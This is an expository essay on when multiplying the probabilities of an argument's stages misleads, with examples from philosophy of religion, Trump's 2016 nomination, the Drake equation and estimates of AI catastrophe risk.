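Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper, starts from the neglected second term. Swinburne pointed out that Plantinga had calculated the probability that all the steps are true together, but that the doctrines could be true even if some steps were false. For instance, God might have raised Jesus to endorse the teaching of the church Jesus founded, even though that teaching was not a sensible extension of Jesus's own. Swinburne admitted that this may not be very probable, but said that the total must include the probability of this and every other way the doctrines could be true.

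He was right, but the gain has a limit. Some steps can't be bypassed because they are part of the conclusion. Christian doctrine can't be true if there is no God, and Swinburne counts the resurrection among the doctrines. If Plantinga's 0.9 for God and a middle value of 0.7 for the resurrection are correct, and the 0.7 doesn't depend on the steps in between, then no set of routes can raise the total above 0.63.

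Swinburne also tested the objection by the method of the parallel case, which means trying an argument of the same form on a subject where the right answer is known. He chose subjects where we know that long arguments succeed. Someone who draws 90 widgets at random from a box of 100 and finds them all red can be about 90% sure that the last ten are red as well. That conclusion combines ten claims, and for their product to reach 0.9, each must have a probability of almost 0.99, given the ones before. A page about the life of Julius Caesar may contain dozens of claims and still be very probably true throughout, if the claims fit together and the evidence is good. William Lane Craig, another defender of the historical case, added the black hole Cygnus X-1. Astronomers are confident that it exists, even though their belief depends on general relativity, the uniformity of natural laws and several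 measurements.

These cases show that a long argument can be strong, but they don't show that multiplying the probabilities is a mistake. Six independent hypotheses at 0.9 have only a 53% chance of all being true. Astronomers avoid such a low figure because they have good reason to put most of their hypotheses far above 0.9. Plantinga could reply that he saw no such reason for the resurrection.

### Evidence that arrives along the way

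Timothy McGrew made a more important reply in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004), and Swinburne also made it, separately from the point about other routes. As Craig explains McGrew's reply, Plantinga held the evidence fixed while he made the hypothesis longer. A historian who moves from "God exists" to "God raised Jesus" brings in new evidence, such as the reports of an empty tomb, which can raise the probability of the earlier steps as well as the later one.

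New evidence can make a long claim more probable than one of its parts was before, as Anna's journey shows. Before she left, the probability that her train would be punctual was 0.9, and the probability that it would be punctual and she would catch the ferry was 0.72. Suppose the probability that the train would be late and she would still catch the ferry was 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now she sends her mother a photograph from the deck, and nobody doubts that it is genuine. The probability that the train was punctual and she caught the ferry is now 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), or about 0.99. That is higher than the probability of a punctual train alone before the photograph, which was 0.9. The longer claim still isn't more probable than the shorter one, because the photograph has also raised the probability of a punctual train to about 0.99.

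In a later book, *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, Swinburne considered the evidence in two stages. He supposed that general evidence gives the existence of God a probability of only one half, then added the historical evidence about Jesus. He judged that historical evidence to have a probability of about 0.1 if God had become incarnate and 0.001 if not, a likelihood ratio of 100. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.25 for an incarnation would end at 0.97. Her probability for God's existence would also have to rise to at least 0.97, because an incarnation requires a God. If the ratio were 2 instead of 100, her probability for an incarnation would end at 0.4.

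This correction refutes only part of Plantinga's argument. He defined his background knowledge as everything we know apart from faith, including historical facts. His multiplication is correct on that definition, but every probability in it, including the one for God's existence, must already take the historical evidence into account. Swinburne had concluded that God's existence is "more probable than not", and Plantinga wrongly argued that Christian doctrine could be no better supported than that, even if every later step were certain. Swinburne reached his conclusion from general evidence, so it doesn't limit what a person should believe after considering the rest of the evidence. The correction has less effect on Plantinga's figure of 0.35, which would rise only to about 0.39 if his 0.9 for God's existence were replaced with certainty. The steps about Jesus and the church lower the total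 most, so anyone who wants a much higher figure has to argue for higher probabilities there.

Agnaldo Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, claimed that the problem vanishes. He imagined a skeptic who gives Christian doctrine a probability of 0.1, and used Bayes's theorem to update it on Plantinga's first three steps in turn. The probability rose to 0.45, 0.81 and then 0.91. But this treats "God exists" as something the skeptic has learned, when she gives it a probability of 0.2. Plantinga warned against exactly this. The 0.91 is her probability for the doctrine if all three steps are true. She has learned none of them, so her actual probability is still 0.1.

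### Plantinga's answer in 2006

Plantinga answered his critics in *Historical Arguments and Dwindling Probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied in the same volume of the journal with *On the historical argument*. Accounts of his answer differ. According to Craig, Plantinga accepted Timothy McGrew's analysis and insisted that he had objected only to Swinburne's first formulation of the argument. Lydia McGrew says in a blog post, *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010), that he was still making the mistake. By her account, he argued that an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of about 0.5 can never come to believe in the resurrection, since "God raised Jesus" can't be more probable than "God exists".

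Both reports could be accurate if Plantinga granted the general point but overlooked it in his new argument. The argument Lydia McGrew describes does fail. The resurrection can't be more probable than God's existence on the same evidence, but the agnostic gave God's existence a probability of 0.5 before she considered the testimony. She can keep 0.5 as a ceiling on the probability of the resurrection only if the testimony doesn't change the probability of God's existence, and she has to consider the testimony to find that out.

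### Crisp's revival

Thomas Crisp saw this and tried to repair the objection in 2009. Lydia McGrew's *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) sets out his argument and replies to it. Crisp agreed that the probability of God's existence before considering the historical evidence is not generally an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection. He argued that it nearly is in this case, because the historical evidence hardly bears on whether there is a god of some kind. The claim that some powerful, non-physical person exists gives us little reason to expect reports of an empty tomb in Jerusalem, so he thought the likelihood ratio was either unknowable or not far above 1. Even a ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.67, and the resurrection can't be more probable than that.

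McGrew answers with an example in which she has never heard of Croatia and gets an e-mail from Ante Tiric, who says he lives there and asks her some questions about philosophy. The e-mail is strong evidence that both Ante and Croatians exist, because it would be very strange to get it if there were no Croatians. But she has no idea how likely she would be to get such an e-mail if Croatians do exist, so by Crisp's method she should conclude that it is hardly any evidence for Croatians, and therefore hardly any evidence for Ante.

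Her parallel case shows that Crisp made a mistake. He looked only at the top half of the ratio, but a ratio can be large even if both its parts are tiny. Whether it is large for the resurrection depends on how often reports like the ones we have would arise without one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the probability that God exists starts at 0.5, and that if he does, there is one chance in a thousand that he would raise Jesus. Suppose also that such reports would follow a real resurrection one time in ten. If they would arise without a resurrection only once in a million cases, whether or not God exists, then the ratio for God's existence is about 100 and the resurrection ends up 98% probable. If they would arise once in a thousand cases, the ratio is 1.1, much as Crisp supposed, and the resurrection ends up about 5% probable.

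Everything therefore depends on how likely people were to make those reports if nothing miraculous had happened. By McGrew's account, Crisp listed the historical evidence without examining it, so he had no basis for ruling out the first case. McGrew believes the chance of such reports without a miracle is almost inexpressibly small. In *A Cumulative Case Resurrection of Jesus* (2009), she and Timothy McGrew estimated that the evidence could raise a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 0.9999, which means multiplying the odds by roughly 10⁴⁴.

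The McGrews got so large a number by treating the testimonies of thirteen men as independent evidence. They argue that this assumption understates their case, because the ways the disciples influenced one another are more likely if the resurrection happened. But the philosopher John Earman, whose criticism of Hume on miracles they praise, is inclined to attribute reports of this kind to collective hysteria. If one or two disciples convinced the rest, the thirteen testimonies might be little stronger evidence than one or two.

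## When does multiplying the stages give the wrong answer?

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed what Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party's convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 0.5s together gives about 0.016, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2%.

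By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. If he still had a 50% chance of passing each of the last two, his chance of winning the nomination had risen to 25%, but betting markets put it at 74%. He won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the episode to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of multiplying many underestimated probabilities. He said he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to.

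The 74% doesn't show that 2% was too low in August. Silver could have started from 2% and still agreed with the markets in March by giving the first four stages about 41% each and the last two 86% each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's piece, grants that a low starting figure may have been reasonable. The doubtful number is the 50% for each remaining stage once Trump has passed four. Silver did later decide that he had started too low. MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% was a mistake but that 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate". Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) lists more of his conclusions, including that he had no statistical model behind the early figures and that one nomination is too little to judge a probability by.

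### Stages that succeed or fail together

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that each stage needs a conditional probability, one that assumes Trump has already succeeded at every earlier stage. He suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the spring 2016 primaries by picturing him as he was in August 2015, before he had won anything. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver and his team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had both faded quickly four years earlier. That comparison suggested Trump was likely to stumble at every stage, so if it was wrong, it was wrong about all six.

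A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose that an outcome needs five stages, and that there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the conditions are good and each stage has a 0.9 chance of success, or they are bad and each has a 0.1 chance. Nobody knows which. Before anything happens, each stage has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and multiplying 0.5 five times gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is

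0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The chain rule gives the same answer if each stage's probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. One success raises the probability of good conditions from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second stage has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two successes, good conditions are almost certain.

| Stage | Probability at the start | Probability if all earlier stages succeed |
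|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.30 |

In an extreme case, the first stage determines all the others. If a jar holds 100 jelly beans that are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the probability of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because once the first bean is blue the rest must be. Multiplying together a probability of 1/3 for each bean instead gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

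Conditioning can also lower the later probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten steps to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They thought progress toward such AI would make heavy regulation more likely, and also war, since a country that feared for its markets and its army might attack. They therefore gave a lower probability of avoiding each than they would have without that progress.

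Someone can know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every number on the earlier problems not having happened. For instance, he estimated the risk of his cryonics organization going out of business only for futures in which society had not collapsed.

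A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece explained why this might not be enough. By Kaufman's figures, he had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen without a mishap. If that did happen, it would be surprising enough to need an explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. In such a world, somebody is also more likely to invent a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to account for this and similar effects in about 30 probabilities. He agreed that this is very difficult and a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

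### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

Even someone who conditions correctly can go wrong by avoiding probabilities close to 1. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 0.9, and a critic splits it into 24 stages that must all succeed. A reader who gives each stage 0.95 may think she is being generous, but 0.95²⁴ is 0.29, and with 100 stages the result would be 0.006. To get 0.9 from 24 stages, she would have to give each one about 0.996, a failure rate below 1 in 200. Few people would give a step in a speculative argument a probability that high.

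The reader in this example is slightly too cautious about each stage and so ends up badly overconfident that the claim is false. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, because they have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 90% sure. Yet the markets' 74% in March 2016 implied probabilities about that high for Trump's last two stages, such as 0.9 for collecting enough delegates and 0.8 for then winning the convention. Yudkowsky wrote that those numbers would have sounded arrogant without the markets.

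The marble experiment gives some support to this part of his argument, since the students rated very likely draws too low and unlikely ones too high. Psychologists call this bias toward the middle conservatism, and *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes it and other biases to random noise in otherwise sound reasoning. If that is right, it affects honest readers as well as critics who want a low answer. But people judging a real argument may also be too sure of a premise they like. One commenter on Yudkowsky's piece saw no evidence that the fallacy was common and worried more about people who trust flimsy models.

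### Stages that an outcome can skip

The third error is to treat a stage as required when it is optional. Trump collected so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was no obstacle. Removing that stage barely changes Silver's answer, since five stages at 50% still give only 3%. The error is larger when the calculation leaves out a whole alternative route to the outcome.

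*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a second route in its formula for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Suppose transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and then takes over with probability p₂. After a takeover, disaster can happen in one way with probability p₃ or, if it doesn't, in another way with probability p₄. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second adds 6.25%. Multiplying only the stages of the first route would miss a third of the total probability of disaster.

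The missing part can be large. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the argument that misaligned AI will destroy humanity or take control from it into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. He separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8%. Anyone who quoted his 2.6% as the chance of an AI catastrophe would have left out most of the danger he saw.

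Multiplying the stages can give too low a probability when the list includes events that could prevent an outcome but omits events that could bring it about. The last five steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast are that regulation, a delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression do not derail progress. Their first five steps have a joint probability of about 1%, and the last five reduce this to 0.4%. They included no steps for events that could get a late project finished on time, such as an international race to build AI. If three independent events of that kind each had a 5% chance of doing so, the total would be nearly 15%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that most projects that miss the deadline would miss it by decades, so an event is much less likely to rescue a late project than to derail one that is on schedule.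 But they would need to be very confident of that to keep the total below 1%.

### The reply that only the inputs are at fault

None of these errors is in the multiplication. If every input is the right conditional probability, the chain rule gives the exact chance that all the stages succeed. The stages don't have to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. On this view, "multiple-stage fallacy" is a bad name because it suggests that splitting a claim is a mistake. A critic who uses the name still has to identify which number is wrong or which route is missing.

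Kaufman defended multiplying stages. He accepted that people can mislead themselves this way, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had condemned the method on the basis of two examples, one of which was about a future nobody has seen. A fair test would need many more cases. Kaufman offered one from business, where companies often predict how many people will buy something by estimating how many will complete each step towards the purchase. He said this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. In a discussion of his post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

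These examples count against a blanket ban on the method, but they come from fields with plenty of feedback. A company can see how many visitors leave at each step, and a superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) soon learns how her questions turned out. Someone who splits an argument about cryonics or the end of humanity never gets that feedback. The method may be as good there as anywhere else, while the probabilities put into it are much worse.

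Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to defend their own use of multiplication. They admitted that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and tested whether theirs was a trick by moving the deadline from 2043 to 2100. They dropped one step that no longer mattered, raised the probabilities of the others, and got 41%. So the list of steps doesn't guarantee a tiny answer, but the test doesn't show that their probabilities for 2043 were high enough. They gave a 99% chance to building enough chips and power plants by 2100, but gave no step more than 95% for 2043.

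The dispute over the 2.6% was about whether Bentham's Bulldog had really conditioned each estimate on the earlier failures or had only said so. He knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. His figures for failure were 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The second is the chance that ordinary training doesn't make the systems safe, the third the chance that more sophisticated methods don't either, and the fourth the chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the estimates conditional doesn't prevent the error, and he objected in particular to taking a general, outside view of each step. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than it looked, and other methods are more likely to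 fail too. Raising the third and fourth figures to 0.6 for that reason would triple the answer to 7.8%. Harms didn't prove that those figures should be higher, but he was right to question whether they fully reflected the earlier failures.

### Long lists of ways to fail

The same mistakes can make a disaster look almost certain, because they make whichever outcome has to pass every stage look improbable. In the example with 24 stages, a reader who gave each stage a probability of 0.95 was also giving it a 5% chance of failing. Together, those chances made overall failure 71% likely, although the right figure was 10%. Someone who wants a bridge, a treaty or an AI system to look doomed can therefore list every condition it has to meet and ask the audience not to be too confident about any of them.

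Harms gave an example that points toward doom, the conclusion he favors. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive each year in turn. Someone asked about a distant year such as 2093 might say she knows little about it, but a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. If she gives the same answer for all 100 years and multiplies, she gets a 37% chance of survival (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 63% chance of doom.

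She has made the same conditioning error as in the five-stage case. When she estimates the risk for 2093, she should assume that humanity has already lived with superintelligence for decades, which would be good evidence that it is not very dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that the systems are harmless, and that otherwise they carry a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as she said, but the risk over the century is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the systems are harmless in every year.

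Adding the probabilities in a list can also exaggerate a risk. If several disasters are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them will happen is the sum of their probabilities, so small overestimates add up. In the first version of his cryonics estimate, Kaufman included so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. He later cut them back, partly because discussion had convinced him that his list of named problems was nearly complete.

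### Testing the product

A reader can look for these errors without knowing the right answer, for example by splitting the claim at different points or into fewer stages. If the estimates are consistent, the product will stay about the same. Someone who gives every stage 0.95 will get 0.29 from 24 stages, 0.81 from four and 0.95 from one. Silver would have failed this test if he had been willing to give each stage 50% however the claim was split. Three stages would have given Trump a 12.5% chance, which is in the range Silver later endorsed, and two would have given 25%. Kaufman's version of the test compares a general claim with its parts. A person who gives 50% to "we go to war", and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China, is inconsistent unless she thinks any war would be with both.

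It also helps to estimate the claim's probability directly, preferably before multiplying anything. In Trump's case, one could have asked how often a candidate who leads the polls for months wins the nomination. Kiwiblog observed that Trump led almost every poll for half a year and that anyone who looked only at the polls would have expected him to win. Silver cautioned that there have been too few past nominations for such a frequency to be reliable. Direct estimates also have faults, since people who judge a chain of events by feel usually overestimate its probability. A large gap between the direct estimate and the product is a reason to recheck both.

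The most demanding test is to apply the same method to the opposite outcome. For Trump to lose, someone else had to win, and every rival faced the same six stages. If each of the seventeen main candidates had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, the chance that any of them would be nominated was only about 27%. Silver would no doubt have given some of the others better odds, but he would have had to say which ones, and why they were more likely than Trump to survive each stage.

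The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a more general form of this test for AI. Most writers list ways in which AI could destroy humanity, or permanently take away its control, and estimate the probability of each. Dung reasoned that they are bound to miss some, so their total is a lower bound on the risk. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead listed four ways for humanity to survive: AI progress stops for technical reasons, society halts it, the systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or people manage to detect and disable dangerous ones. They then multiplied the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the ones before it have failed. This method will miss some ways to survive, so Dung took its result as an upper bound. He thought, for example, that the three had neglected a world in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check.

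If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. Suppose a reader adds up her disaster scenarios and gets a lower bound of 40%. She then gives each of the four survival stories a 30% chance of working if the earlier ones fail, so the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which contradicts her first figure. She may have overrated some of the disasters or been too hopeful about one or more of the survival stories.

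Agreement among the answers is less informative, because Dung's bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are accurate. If all four probabilities are too low, their product is not an upper bound. A reader with a false belief about how AI systems learn will use it in every split, in the direct estimate and in the negation, and may get much the same wrong answer each time.

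## When does it matter that the inputs are ranges and not single numbers?

So far each stage of an argument has had a single probability. That number is a point estimate, a best guess used in place of a range of possible values. For a speculative premise, the range may be very wide. Calculating with the ranges instead can change a result from nearly impossible to about as likely as not, or it can leave the result unchanged.

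### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning aliens. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even a small chance of a civilization at each one should have produced many, and some should have had time to spread or become noticeable. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the fact that we have seen no sign of them.

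In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how many years a detectable civilization lasts. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2013) reports early answers of two million, one million and fewer than 100. Prantzos calls filling in plausible values "rather meaningless" because nobody knows the last four factors.

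Most people who used the Drake equation gave each factor a single value. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this practice created the paradox. If N is the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ᴺ. N is above 100 in 64% of the published estimates collected in the paper. At N = 100, the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so anyone who trusts such an estimate has to find it astonishing that we have detected no one.

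### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

Sandberg and colleagues used a toy model to show what goes wrong when single numbers replace ranges. In the model, the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2, so the obvious point estimate for each is 0.1. Multiplying nine of these estimates gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is again 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

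A Monte Carlo simulation keeps the ranges. A computer draws a random value for each of the nine factors, multiplies the values, and works out how likely an empty galaxy would be if they were correct. It does this many times and averages the results. The average was a 21.45% chance of an empty galaxy.

The mean in the simulation is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, but it depends on a minority of draws in which most of the factors are high and the expected number can be in the tens of thousands. Half of the draws give fewer than nine, and about a quarter give fewer than one. Scott Alexander described an extreme version in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be a paradox, because it would just mean the coin landed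 tails.

### Ranges for the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues first took their ranges from the literature. They split dozens of published calculations into their separate factors, then built new calculations by picking a value for each factor at random from the published values. The mean of the results was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, but 30% of them were below one. Together, the published guesses imply almost a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even though the researchers who made them mostly sounded confident that we are not.

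Those guesses are a weak point. A critic traced six of the lowest figures for life and intelligence to their sources and found that four did not match. In one case, the cited book gave 10% instead of the very low figure attributed to it, and only as an illustration.

The authors chose the second set of ranges themselves. For most factors they treated every power of ten within some interval as equally likely, such as 100 to 10 billion years for the life of a civilization. For the origin of life they multiplied a rate of chemical events by the volume of suitable material and the time available. The volume alone could vary by 20 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and the rate by far more. If the first self-copying molecule had to assemble by chance, the wait grows exponentially with its size, and nobody knows how large it had to be. They used a bell curve over powers of ten, centered on one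 origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

With these inputs the mean was 27 million civilizations and the median 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

They then took the silence into account, which raised the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars had little effect, but the absence of any sign that aliens have settled our part of the galaxy had a large one. Nearly all of the adjustment was to the estimate for the origin of life, the least certain factor, and hardly any was to how long civilizations last. In this model, the paradox is therefore very weak evidence that civilizations destroy themselves, although some people had taken it as a warning that they do.

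### Is the origin of life really that uncertain?

Critics have mostly attacked the 50 orders of magnitude. That bell curve gives a 50% chance that life starts at least once per habitable planet on average, a 42% chance that it starts less than once per ten billion planets, and only an 8% chance of anything in between. The model is therefore close to Alexander's coin, and anyone who accepts the curve has already accepted most of the conclusion. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

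They defend the wide curve by arguing that a narrower one would imply knowledge that nobody has. The same critic replied that random assembly is a poor guide to early chemistry, which probably had catalysts to speed it up, and preferred a range of 0.01 to 1 for the fraction of habitable planets with life. With some other changes, this range gave a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that we are alone in the universe.

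That range relied partly on a 2002 calculation by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis. From the early appearance of life on Earth, they concluded with 95% confidence that life arises on more than 13% of similar planets. But as *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) explains, they had started by assuming that the fraction of such planets where life arises was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. That assumption implies 99.9% confidence, before considering any evidence, that life arises on more than one planet in a thousand. There is also an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the person reasoning could never have observed some facts. Nobody could live on a planet where life began too late for observers to evolve.

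The finding that we may be alone in the galaxy requires much less uncertainty in the inputs than the finding that we may be alone in the observable universe. Suppose we give the origin of life the range that Sandberg and colleagues gave to intelligence, 0.001 to 1, and keep their other ranges. By a rough calculation, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still about a quarter. But they count us as alone in the observable universe only if N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, is below 10⁻¹⁰, and N can't fall below 10⁻⁸ with these ranges, so the chance that we are alone in the universe becomes zero.

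A newer objection points the same way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) notes that the model treats life on Earth as telling us nothing about other planets, and adds a lower limit based on the fact that humanity exists. (People who accept the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, would also expect more company.)

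| Inputs | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same model, re-estimated in 2026 | 48% | 26% |
| The 2026 model with its lower limit | 32% | 2.4% |
| The critic's preferred ranges | 6% | about 0% |

The second and third rows should agree, and the gap probably comes from a mix-up of units. The model gives roughly 48% and 26% if the standard deviation is 50 powers of e (about 22 orders of magnitude) instead of 50 powers of ten.

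Even the critic's 6% is vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁴. Sandberg and colleagues were right that point estimates made an empty galaxy look far too surprising, and no choice of ranges in the table restores the original paradox. Their suggestion that we may well be alone in the observable universe is much less secure. Evidence could eventually narrow the range. Brian Lacki proposed an even wider range in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), and pointed out that it implies we should never find independent life on any exoplanet. Astronomers may be able to look for signs of such life on the nearest exoplanets within decades.

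### When ranges change the answer

The mean number of civilizations in the toy model was 100 with or without ranges, and this follows from a general rule. If X and Y are independent, then

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y),

and the same holds for any number of independent factors. So if the answer we want is the mean of a product, and each point estimate is the mean of its range, the ranges make no difference.

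This applies to the probability that a chain of events happens once. Anna's 0.8 chance of catching the ferry might be the average of 0.95 in calm weather and 0.65 in rough weather, each equally likely. If the weather affects nothing else in her plan, her 0.8 chance of catching the ferry and the 0.65 chance that the whole plan works stay the same.

Ranges matter if the answer is a non-linear function of the product, meaning its graph isn't a straight line. One example is the chance of an empty galaxy, e⁻ᴺ, where N is the product. If N is equally likely to be 0 or 200, using its mean of 100 gives e⁻¹⁰⁰, but the actual chance is about one half. The same problem arises with any question about whether something happens at least once in many tries, if the tries share the same unknown odds.

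Ranges also matter if the inputs are correlated. If rough weather delays trains as well as ferries, Anna can't just multiply the two averages, for the same reason that five stages at 50% each had a 30% chance of all succeeding, not 3%. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel considered the extreme case in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015), where three unknown factors are always equal. If each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, their product averages 1/4, compared with 1/8 if they are independent.

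A best guess may not be the mean. Someone who thinks a fraction could be anything from 0.001 to 1, with each power of ten equally likely, will probably guess the middle power, about 0.03. The mean of that range is 0.14. For two such independent fractions, multiplying the guesses gives 0.001, but the mean of the product is 0.02.

### Bates on AI risk

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied the simulation to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control system if people build artificial general intelligence. The essay won a $25,000 third prize, though Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

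Bates asked 42 people from online forums interested in AI risk to give a probability for each of six stages, adapted from Carlsmith's. The average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. He then had a computer build 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each stage, and multiplied the six answers. The average forecast was 1.6%.

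Both figures depend on an unusual kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. To find it, convert n probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert back. In the discussion that followed the essay, Bates also reported results from ordinary averages:

| How to combine the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each stage by odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each stage in the ordinary way, then multiply | 9.7% |
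| Build 5,000 mixed forecasts, take the ordinary average | 9.7% |
| Build 5,000 mixed forecasts, average by odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, take the ordinary average | 17.3% |

The second and third rows match, as the rule for independent factors requires. The simulation was meant to show the effect of uncertainty, but it did not change the mean. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the way Bates averaged.

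Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to pool different people's opinions, and Bates thought it a reasonable default here. But he described his 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, and the geometric mean of odds gives the wrong probability when averaging over possible worlds. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the probability of disaster is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Bates's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall risk, because the risk was at least 50% in about 5% of his simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

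The last row shows what happens when the inputs are correlated. People who gave a high probability at one stage tended to give high ones elsewhere, and the simulation removed this correlation by mixing different people's answers. Some people skipped questions, which may also account for part of the gap. Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", though he didn't think the problem was fatal.

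Bates gave three reasons for expecting AI risk to behave like the Fermi paradox: the estimate comes from multiplying conditional probabilities, those probabilities are very uncertain, and one outcome is drastically different from the rest. But the ranges mattered for Fermi because Sandberg and colleagues were asking whether any of 100 billion stars had produced a civilization, which depends on e⁻ᴺ, and not because of any of these three features. Bates was asking whether one chain of events will happen on one planet, and the probability of that is the mean of the product.

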